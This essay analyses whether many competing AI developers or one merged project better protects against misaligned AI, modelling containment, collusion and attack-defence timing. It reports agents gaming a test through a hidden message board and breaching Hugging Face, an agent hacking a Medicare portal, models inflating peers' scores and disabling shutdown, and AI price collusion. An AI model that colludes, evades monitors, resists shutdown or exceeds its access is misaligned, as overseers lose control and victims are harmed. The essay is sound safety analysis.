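If a single system would give humanity only a 10 per cent chance of survival, many competing systems could easily do better. Suppose that peaceful competition among them gave humanity a 30 per cent chance. War would have to ruin more than two-thirds of the good outcomes before the single system became the better choice. But if each system had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a single system would be safe nine times out of ten. A large population would almost certainly include misaligned systems,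 and the others would have to stop them more than nine times out of ten to do better. The thought experiment therefore appeals most to people who expect alignment to fail, while the extra-draws argument is strongest for those who expect each developer to succeed.

The argument also works only if there are many independent systems, and there are only about three to ten frontier developers. A company may run millions of copies of a model, but if the model is misaligned, so are all the copies. With ten independent systems, there is a 35 per cent chance that none is aligned. The table shows the chance that enough systems are aligned, for different assumptions about how many are needed.

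| Share that must be aligned for humanity to be safe | 1 system | 10 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| A fifth | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Three-tenths | 10% | 7% | Under 0.001% |

Having more AI systems mostly makes the outcome depend less on luck. With 100 systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, humanity would be safe 98 per cent of the time if 5 aligned systems were enough, but would almost certainly lose if 20 were needed. Correlated failures further weaken the argument that other systems would check a misaligned one. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all ten developers succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one aligned system falls from 65 to 38 per cent.

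Counting systems also assumes that they have comparable power. If a tenth of AI systems were aligned but had only a hundredth of the computing power, they would offer little protection. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model of attack and defence times, a single system wins when the others lag too far behind.

People's bargaining power is harder to assess. Small states can bargain with larger ones because they have territory, soldiers and goods that the larger states want. Similarly, people now own the data centres and power stations that AI systems need, so a misaligned system might well prefer human help to human opposition. That advantage would shrink as AI systems took over running the economy, so the coalition argument is most convincing for the first few years.

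### Who would notice

Rival companies can test each other's released models. Lynch and colleagues, from Anthropic and three other organisations, published the transcripts of their tests, so the other companies could check the claims about their models.

Lynch and colleagues' labelling test was not neutral between companies, but it suggests that an outside checker helps, since Claude models mislabelled another Claude model's refusals far more often than other companies' models did. Clearer instructions with a stricter definition of non-compliance also helped. They reduced Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86 to 7 per cent, and most models from other companies made almost no errors. But when the researchers kept the looser definition and let the models decline to answer, some Claude models still chose the wrong label in up to 27 per cent of cases. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms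 to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends overseers that, like human regulators, have no stake in the rewards of the systems they watch.

Rivals have a commercial motive to expose each other's failures, but they usually see only released models. A developer's most capable model may spend months in training and internal use before release, and could do harm during that time. A rival may also keep quiet about a failure if it fears that publicity would bring stricter rules for the whole industry.

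A real incident in July 2026 tested outside detection. OpenAI was running a hacking test that included some impossible tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the test was scored.

OpenAI had already received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that after an outage on 4 July, OpenAI cleared the board, fixed the weakness and resumed training, but the agents had a new board two days after the fix.

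Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, which had spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own, and that it had made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

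The incident supports part of the case for many developers. An outsider acted on a problem that the developer thought it had fixed, and another developer's model was available when the leading models refused to help. But Hugging Face does not build frontier models, and it had a strong motive to look because it was the victim. Even a world with only one frontier developer would have potential victims with security teams. The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, and their thousands of hurried actions were easier to spot than the behavior of a system that waits for a good opportunity would be.

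Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws before an attack. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave organisations including Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike early access to a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Fixing such flaws protects against a misaligned system even if nobody has noticed the misalignment.

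### Outside assessors

Independent assessors can examine models that rival developers have no access to. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

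An earlier investigation shows what such access can achieve. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident. They read unredacted records of the agents' reasoning, which no rival could have done. Without their report, the public would have had far less detail from anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for only two days but invited them back twice, and better data led them to expand and revise their findings.

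The investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded whether its safeguards worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It could also redact anything that was not public, and the investigators could not question the main model involved. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

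Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied its own GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, and copies of the same model had been among the agents in the test. If a model tends to overlook or excuse certain behaviour, it might do so both as a participant and as an investigator. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but a company may not want to send its secrets to a competitor.

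Outside assessors can make AI development safer whether there is one developer or many. With several developers, assessors can compare them, and an assessor who sees a problem at one company knows to look for it at the next. But if every company relies on the same few organisations, those organisations may miss the same flaw everywhere, and each new developer leaves a small group of experts with less time for each company.

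### The fear that AIs would side with each other

Any check that relies on AI systems assumes that they will not cooperate against the people using them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expect that the systems would cooperate. On the book's website, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares such checks to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the city's treasure for themselves.

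Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone can build a suitable AI to watch the others. It would have to be clever enough to understand every trick the other AIs might try, but not so clever that it becomes dangerous itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect misaligned systems to have the strongest incentive to collude when people use them to help build an aligned superintelligence. If that work succeeded, the misaligned systems would lose their last chance at power, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage it together.

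Thane Ruthenis argues on the Alignment Forum that ordinary bargaining would be enough for AIs to join forces against people. Powerful parties that hate each other often combine to exploit a weaker one, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than the weaker party can negotiate with either. Other versions of the objection propose that superintelligent systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and cooperate without communicating, or that they might let each other inspect their code to prove that they would keep a promise. Ruthenis finds these ideas plausible but doesn't think the objection needs them.

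In Ruthenis's example, two rival industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them against the other. The offer is good, but the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Each uses the offer to bargain with the other, which responds with a better proposal, and eventually they divide the territory between them.

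The example directly challenges the idea that humanity could protect itself by joining a coalition. But Ruthenis assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a tenth of them do, and an aligned system could negotiate for us as fast as the others. The Iroquois are also a partial exception to the historical pattern. They kept much of their independence for decades by playing Britain and France against each other, but lost most of that leverage after France gave up its North American territory in 1763.

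### Drexler's reply

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks researchers have dismissed a promising approach, using AI systems to check one another, because they wrongly assume that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. He argues that collusion becomes harder with more participants and greater differences between them, especially if one defector can expose it. A designer can create these conditions by having some systems propose answers and others criticise them, and by giving each system only the information it needs.

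If each of 20 AI systems involved in a plot had an independent 10 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88 per cent. If all 20 were copies that made the same choice, the chance would be only 10 per cent. The same formula makes having many developers look dangerous, because it also gives the chance that at least one of them builds a misaligned system.

Drexler's argument is about AI systems that people deliberately set up to check each other, mainly by answering questions. Rival companies' products interact under conditions much less favourable for checking.

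| Drexler's conditions that hinder collusion | A purpose-built group of AI checkers | Rival companies' systems in everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Many must take part | The designer can add more checkers | Few developers, though each model has many copies |
| One defector can ruin the plot | Any critic can raise the alarm | A few strong systems may not need the others |
| The participants differ | The designer can mix models and roles | Training data are similar, later training differs |
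| Communication is limited | The designer controls the channels | Agents can exchange messages over the internet |
| Each decision stands alone | Each question can go to a fresh copy | Agents may deal with each other repeatedly |
| They lack shared knowledge of their situation | The designer can withhold context | Much of the context is public |

Having several developers supplies some of the variety that Drexler wants, but somebody still has to arrange for the systems to check one another. A single company could also build a group of models that do this, though they would probably share more flaws than models from several companies.

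In the discussion of Drexler's post, Yudkowsky replied that 20 systems much smarter than people would almost certainly cooperate if they would all gain from it. He argued that they would not need similar goals, since two systems with different plans for the universe might both prefer sharing it to letting humans switch them off. He accepted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked how these weaker systems would protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed having the weaker systems help design strong defences in advance.

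Drexler also pointed out that he was answering a claim that collusion is inevitable, so he needed only to show that some arrangements would prevent it. Another commenter found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing a safety strategy need to know how likely it is to work. Drexler gives good reasons to try such arrangements, but not to rely on them to control systems far more capable than today's.

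Cooperation between AI systems could also favour people. A third commenter expected at least some systems to be partly aligned, each with different faults. If one wanted people to survive without pleasure and another wanted them to have more pleasure, the natural compromise would be to let people survive as they are. Such systems would have common ground for a lasting alliance. Fully misaligned systems would eventually turn on each other, but they might turn on people first.

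### Competition and selfish systems

The share of aligned systems might fall over time. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition works like natural selection, because AI systems vary and people copy the designs that succeed. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught, so the second will sometimes win business the first cannot. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. He concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

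Small advantages compound quickly. If misaligned systems spread 10 per cent faster than aligned ones in each generation, a population that began 90 per cent aligned would be 57 per cent aligned after 20 generations and 7 per cent after 50. Hendrycks thinks a generation of AI systems could eventually last only minutes.

However, people still decide which systems to copy, and they can reward honesty. A business that discovers its AI has lied to it may well switch to another, and courts can penalise lawbreaking. Hendrycks himself proposes careful design of AI systems' motivations, limits on what they can do and institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is strongest where misconduct brings an advantage and nobody detects it. It is also in tension with the fear of collusion, because systems that favour only their own spread would make unreliable allies, although they could still cooperate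 for long enough to do serious harm.

### What tests show about collusion

The Hugging Face incident is the largest known example of unauthorised cooperation between AI agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, though the agents also argued and duplicated work.

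These agents all came from one developer, and many had the same problem to solve. Their cooperation is strong evidence against counting copies of a model as separate checks, but much weaker evidence that a Google system would cover for an OpenAI one.

Experiments with simulated markets provide some support for Drexler's point about numbers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) scored how far AI sellers colluded on prices. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three, their scores fell to 0.36 and 0.27. The scores of the other two models that colluded in pairs also fell, by about half. But none of the four stopped colluding altogether, and a group of three is still far from the large, varied groups Drexler has in mind.

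*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found in experiments that telling agents someone was watching generally made their collusion only slightly less severe, and that in one set-up they colluded significantly more after the warning.

AI systems sometimes protect each other from shutdown. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models from six developers routine tasks that could lead to another AI agent's shutdown. The models knew about their past dealings with the other agent but were not told to protect it. All eight sometimes did so, for example by inflating its test scores or interfering with the shutdown. Under some conditions, this happened in up to 99 per cent of runs. The models protected agents more often if those agents had been cooperative, but also protected some that had not been. According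 to Berkeley RDI, Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs when another agent was present, but rarely when it was alone.

This result may reflect reluctance to deliver a verdict with serious consequences for someone the model has worked with, rather than loyalty among AIs. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* later repeated part of the study with five models and found the same general pattern, though the rates for some models were quite different. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI. A model that behaves this way is still a poor inspector, but developers can reduce the problem by not telling it whose work it is judging or what will happen after a low score.

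## Can defenders contain one misaligned system?

Other developers may have aligned systems, and be willing to use them against a misaligned one, and still fail to stop it. The escape fraction, f, is the share of misaligned systems that containment fails to stop. A developer causes a catastrophe only if its system is misaligned, with probability p, and then escapes, with probability f. If developers fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

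1 − (1 − pf)ⁿ

With five developers and both p and f at 10 per cent, the risk is 4.9 per cent. Without containment it would be 41 per cent.

| Risk when each developer has a 10% chance of failure | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every misaligned system escapes | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| Half escape | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| A tenth escape | 1% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
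| One in 100 escapes | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Good containment makes extra developers much less dangerous, but the risk still rises along every row. Another developer lowers the total risk only if its presence makes escape less likely.

### How much an extra developer must help

When pf is small, the total risk is close to npf. Adding a developer raises n to n + 1 and changes the escape fraction from f to a new value, f′. The risk falls only if (n + 1)f′ is less than nf, which means

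f′/f < n/(n + 1)

Going from four developers to five increases the number of draws by a quarter, so the overall risk falls only if the escape fraction drops by more than 20 per cent. The required drop is more than 50 per cent when going from one developer to two, and more than 10 per cent when going from nine to ten. These thresholds are somewhat lower when pf is large, because a catastrophe is already likely and one more draw adds less to the risk.

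The condition gets easier to meet as the field grows, but a large field can meet it and still be more dangerous than a single developer. Suppose governments, security firms and potential victims stop half of all misaligned systems without help from rival developers, and that each rival independently catches a fixed share of the systems that would otherwise have escaped.

| Risk when each developer has a 10% chance of failure | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
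|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals catch nothing | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| Each rival catches 20% | 5% | 7.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Each rival catches 50% | 5% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

If each rival catches 20 per cent, every developer after the fifth lowers the risk, but it takes 13 developers to bring the risk below that from one. If each catches half, five developers are clearly safer than one. Nobody has measured the share that rivals catch. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that all rivals are aligned and that each notices different things.

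### Several systems against one

So far the escape fraction has been an assumption. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, a blog post, tries to derive it from the capabilities of the systems involved. In its scenario, somebody has largely solved alignment and runs many superhuman systems, which are supposed to shut down any that goes out of control. Each system has a random capability and a probability p of going out of control. The others stop it if their combined capability exceeds its own, so the result depends on how well their capabilities combine.

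If defenders cannot combine, only a stronger system can stop a misaligned one, and nothing can stop the strongest. The chance of catastrophe is then p, however many systems there are. If stronger systems are also more likely to be misaligned, adding systems raises that chance, because the strongest of 100 is usually more capable than the strongest of five. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *redundant ai alignment*, suggested why stronger systems might be more likely to be misaligned. People can supervise a weak system well, but a more capable one considers more possible actions and is better at finding harmful ones, such as manipulating its supervisor.

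If the systems combine perfectly, the strongest escapes only when it is stronger than all the others put together. Suppose every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a system with capability x, the chance that the other n − 1 add up to less than x is xⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. Averaging over all values of x gives 1/n!. Any of the n systems might be the one that outweighs the rest, so the chance that some system does is n times as large, or 1/(n − 1)!. That system must also go out of control, so the chance of catastrophe is

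p/(n − 1)!

At p = 5 per cent, the probability is 5 per cent with two systems, 2.5 per cent with three, 0.2 per cent with five and about one in seven million with ten.

Defenders are unlikely to cooperate perfectly, so the post adds a collaboration cost, c. A team of M equal systems has the strength of M¹⁻ᶜ systems. At c = 0.5, four systems working together have the strength of two, and nine have the strength of three. At c = 1, a team is no stronger than one member. The post also multiplies the defenders' strength by a factor, a, which is below 1 when escaping is easier than catching. It assumes that escaping is probably easier, because a system that wants to escape can hide its intentions until the best moment. The middle value in its assumed range for a is 0.37.

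With those values (c = 0.5 and a = 0.37), four equal defenders together have about three-quarters of the strength of one system, so they cannot stop an identical fifth. Every misaligned system then escapes, and with five systems that each have a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, the risk is 23 per cent. The model therefore gives risks from 0.2 to 23 per cent for the same five systems with the same chance of failure.

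Capabilities may also be very unequal. If each improvement multiplies a system's capability instead of adding a fixed amount, the gaps widen over time, and a few systems end up far ahead of the rest. The post simulates an early stage, in which a system one standard deviation above the typical one is 2.7 times as capable, and a later stage, in which it is about 24 times as capable. The simulations draw p from a range that averages 5 per cent and let c take any value from 0 to 1. The results usually favour the escaper.

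In the early stage, the chance of catastrophe is at most 15 per cent with ten systems and at most 1 per cent with 200, both with 95 per cent confidence. In the later stage, the chance is still quite likely to be above 10 per cent, even with 200 systems.

At 95 per cent confidence, the model shows ten systems to be no safer than a single system with nobody to restrain it. The assumed range for p already implies, with the same confidence, that the single system has at most a 15 per cent chance of going out of control. The result for 200 systems is much better, but the model assumes that capabilities are independent, and with so few frontier developers, most of the 200 would be copies. The model also leaves out rogue systems that help one another.

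The post concludes that redundancy would probably help while superhuman AI is new and then become less effective, perhaps quickly. A rogue system could speed up that decline by copying itself until it controlled most of the available computing power.

### How much time the others have

Defenders with enough strength can still act too late. In the lag-attack-defence model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful AI system begins preparing an attack on its rivals as soon as it can, and the second begins preparing a defence as soon as it can. The first prevails if

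attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. Suppose the second is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. The defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack. If the second system is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, the attack comes 54 days before the second system can even start on a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for a few days' uncertainty in each of these times. The first system then has a 0.3 per cent chance of prevailing in the first case and is almost certain to prevail in the second.

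In this model, both systems go through the same process, so the outcome depends only on the gap between them, not on how long they take to become powerful. Gradual progress alone therefore does not protect the system that is behind.

More developers can shorten the lag between the first system to reach the critical capability and the second. Suppose each developer reaches it on a random day in the same 360-day period, an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes four. The first system prevails if the second arrives more than 36 days later, because the defence would then finish after the attack. The chance of this is 81 per cent with two developers, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten.

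A shorter lag doesn't help if defence takes longer than attack. The first system then wins even if the second is only an hour behind, so the number of developers makes no difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue tentatively that this is fairly likely, partly because cyberattacks seem easier than cyberdefence when neither side has invested much.

Rivals may also deter an attack. An attacker has to divide its resources among them and defeat every one, and a system that is unsure whether it is the leader has more reason to defend itself. Suppose a system values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 10, and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If the survivors would punish a failed attack so severely that the system values that outcome at −100, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. But punishment deters a system only if it expects someone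 to survive and retaliate.

The model applies less directly to human safety. It describes AI systems defending themselves, and a system can survive an attack without protecting any people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think other models better suit a conflict between AI and humanity. A short lag is also a disadvantage if the first system is aligned, because it gives that system less time to prepare for misaligned ones. If safety measures make aligned systems slower to build or to act, those systems will tend to be the ones that lag.

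Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several powerful systems, but they doubt that encouraging more developers would make people safer overall. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking systems, and harder to find and disable any such system before release.

If followers stayed about three months behind the leaders, as the best open-weight model was in December 2026, any attack that took less time than that would succeed against them. The other leading companies would then have to provide the defence. People disagree about how long an attack would take. In a discussion of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), one undecided commenter described the view that an escaped superintelligence would easily defeat humanity by building factories that copy themselves as fast as bacteria. Someone replied that even if AI took six months to go from the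 level of a brilliant human to superintelligence, that could be enough time to win a war.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

Scher's argument for fewer developers relies on the claim that human survival is easier to attack than to defend. Scher cites the fragility of human bodies and the record of people who set out to do harm. Assassins have killed 8 per cent of US presidents in office, and a few terrorist attacks account for a large share of all deaths from terrorism, which suggests that more capable attackers would kill many more people. Scher thinks some defences would work, such as controlling who may use advanced computers, destroying the computers or banning advanced AI by treaty. But most of these are forms of central control, so they do little to support the case for many independent developers.

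The main counterargument comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount. If so, people whose aligned systems held 80 per cent of the world's resources could expect to keep about 80 per cent of the influence, and a misaligned outlier would get only roughly its own share. Christiano listed many ways in which the assumption could fail but thought it basically sound. Scher finds those possible failures more convincing than Christiano's conclusion.

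In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. People also make mistakes about their own long-term interests, and an aligned system that respects those mistakes may lose ground to a misaligned one that exploits them. Christiano replied that people wouldn't need to follow every step, because they could ask their AI to gain influence on their behalf and keep them in control of that influence. But Christiano accepted the related worry that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

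Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also concerns influence rather than survival. A misaligned system could release a pathogen that kills people and leaves computers unharmed, and people have no matching weapon. They could shut down data centres, but they would need to find the right ones, and they depend on many of those data centres themselves. The assumption could therefore hold for ordinary economic and political competition but fail in a war where biological weapons threaten only people.

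How far defence can keep up may depend on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled attacks that use software flaws unknown to the defender. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D, the attacker is left with an average of

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds one, the attacker is left with 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the two have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten it is zero. Greater effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for ground invasions. Two small armies on a long border leave many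 gaps for the attacker to break through, and two large ones leave few.

AI could provide the effort needed to reach the later stage. If the attacker finds two of ten flaws and the defenders also find two, the defenders miss an average of 1.6 of the attacker's two. If aligned systems from several companies help the defenders find eight, that average falls to 0.4. Similarity between the AI models may even help the defenders, by making both sides' tools more likely to find the same flaws. But this calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, the defenders must find flaws faster than programmers create them, and then persuade everyone to install the fixes.

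In missile defence, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect higher investment by both sides to keep favouring the attacker. If an attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires one interceptor at each, with an 80 per cent chance of hitting, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires 100, 20 get through. Firing many more interceptors probably wouldn't solve this, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work. Engineered diseases might resemble missiles if each new one needs its own vaccine and a single failure can kill millions. Better air filters and protective equipment would work against many diseases at once, which would be closer to fixing a software flaw.

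History gives some reason to expect the balance between offense and defense to stay stable. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) points to a graph of death rates in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (O'Keefe, 2024) agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that conflict deaths do not measure that balance. Death rates also depend on how often people fight and how much they spend on weapons. If countries responded to a more dangerous weapon by avoiding war, deaths might stay level even though attacking had become easier. Also, in nearly all of that history the attackers were people, who needed food, land and other people as much as the defenders did.

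The balance between attack and defence probably differs by kind of attack, which favours the attacker, who can choose the kind with the weakest defence. Excellent software security would protect power stations and banks and make it harder for a misaligned system to steal computing power, but it would do much less against a pathogen. Scher's claim looks too strong for software and fairly plausible for biology, where there is the least evidence.

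### If defence has the advantage

Even if containment usually works, adding developers increases the expected damage, because each contained failure may do serious harm before anyone stops it. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, five developers will produce half a misaligned system on average and ten will produce one, however low the fraction that escapes containment. If each contained failure shuts down hospitals or banks for a week, doubling the number of developers doubles the expected damage. Developers might learn enough from some of these failures to prevent a worse one.

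Containment by other AI systems also doesn't protect against a flaw that all of them share. The earlier model of shared failure assumes a 10 per cent chance that all developers succeed or fail together. This leaves a 1 per cent risk that they all fail, even if every other failure is perfectly contained.

The misaligned system might also be the strongest. Suppose a misaligned system escapes half the time if it is the strongest and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. With p at 10 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent with one developer, 5.4 per cent with five and 5.9 per cent with ten. Most of the risk comes from the strongest system, so adding developers changes it little unless their systems are close enough in strength to weaken the leader's advantage. If five developers were matched closely enough that a misaligned leader escaped only a quarter of the time, the risk would fall to 2.9 per cent.

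Going by these numbers, the gap between developers may matter as well as how many there are. Five companies with one far ahead may be worse at containing a misaligned system than two that are level, because the four behind add chances of failure but can't stop the leader's system.

### Detection and response in 2026

Recent incidents give some idea of how quickly people notice AI systems doing harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

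OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public website without a password. The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
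|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs, and it took almost another month to tell the agency. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister complained about how long OpenAI took to disclose the incident. Most of the delay came in the months before OpenAI sent the email.

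In terms of the lag-attack-defence model, the attack was over within hours and the response took almost three months. A system that wanted to do serious harm would have had plenty of time. However, this agent was not trying to gain power, and OpenAI said in its email that its review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept its access. An attack that did visible damage would probably have brought a faster response. A system that was deliberately hiding might have taken longer to find or never been found, and the record omits incidents that nobody has noticed.

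Hugging Face's own monitoring, by contrast, caught its break-in within days. Response times in the two cases differed by a factor of perhaps 30, and much of that difference came from the victim's own preparation. Neither case shows that a rival frontier developer would have noticed sooner. In the Medicare case, the evidence was in OpenAI's private records, and another company training agents the same way would have added another huge set of records to check.

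## Would a single project take fewer risks than several?

Merging every frontier developer into a single project might leave just as many chances of producing a misaligned model, because one organisation can train many models. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released three versions of its leading model, Claude Fable, in less than six months of 2026. At that pace, one company would release ten versions in a little over two years, not counting the models it never released.

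All the copies of one model count as a single draw, but a rare fault has far more chances to appear when many copies are running. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of ten million, testers will probably never see it, but a million copies that each do ten tasks a day will together do it about once a day. Retraining a model falls somewhere between keeping the same draw and making a new one. A small update keeps most of the old model, while a long new round of training may change its aims.

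### Ten attempts by one project or by five

Suppose each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system. The chance of at least one misaligned system is 40 per cent whether five projects make two attempts each or one project makes all ten. It falls to 10 per cent if the single project makes only two attempts.

Scher's tightly controlled process relies on inspecting each system before building another. Five projects can inspect their systems too, so inspection alone doesn't favour a single project. If tests catch half of all misaligned systems in time, the 40 per cent risk falls to 22 per cent whether there is one project or five. The advantage of a single project is that it can stop all development after a warning, which matters most when the warning reveals a flaw in a method that everyone uses.

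In a hypothetical case, ten AI systems are built one after another. If the standard training method is sound, each system has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the method is flawed, each has a 50 per cent chance. There is a 10 per cent chance that the method is flawed, and nobody knows in advance whether it is. Any misaligned system that passes inspection causes a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Inspection catches half | Inspection catches nine in ten |
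|---|---|---|
| All ten attempts go ahead regardless | 13.8% | 4.9% |
| Five projects, each stopping only after its own warning | 13.4% | 4.1% |
| One project that stops completely after a warning | 9.3% | 1.9% |

If each of five projects stops only after its own warning, they do little better than projects that never stop, because when one stops, the other four carry on with the same flawed method. They would match the single project if a warning at any one of them stopped all five.

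A single project would still have to choose to stop. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought this would be easier with one project, since fewer people would need convincing. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if a government created the project to beat China, pausing could be politically harder. OpenAI's staff saw warnings during its hacking test weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and the company let the test continue even though it had the authority to stop it.

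### Davidson and Hadshar's case against a merger

Davidson and Hadshar define centralising as either merging all the existing western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They use "western" mostly to mean American, because they expect no serious developers outside the United States and China. Both routes would require substantial US government involvement.

Merging the American companies into a single project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain the companies without a merger. The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's computing power might lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to pause once AI becomes dangerous. But a merger might also convince China that AGI matters more than anything else. China could then pool its own resources, try harder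 to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Their main objection to a merger concerns what people would do with so much power. With no competitors, a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, which is a hidden bias in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or another small group. The government could write rules against all this, but they ask what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring them.

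This is a different danger from misalignment, since a perfectly obedient AI could serve a dictator. One commenter argued that who controls the project matters only if people can control the AI, so the conclusion depends on thinking an AI takeover unlikely. A co-author replied that even someone much more worried about a takeover should be unsure about merging, because it could make the race with China worse. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that having many projects may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

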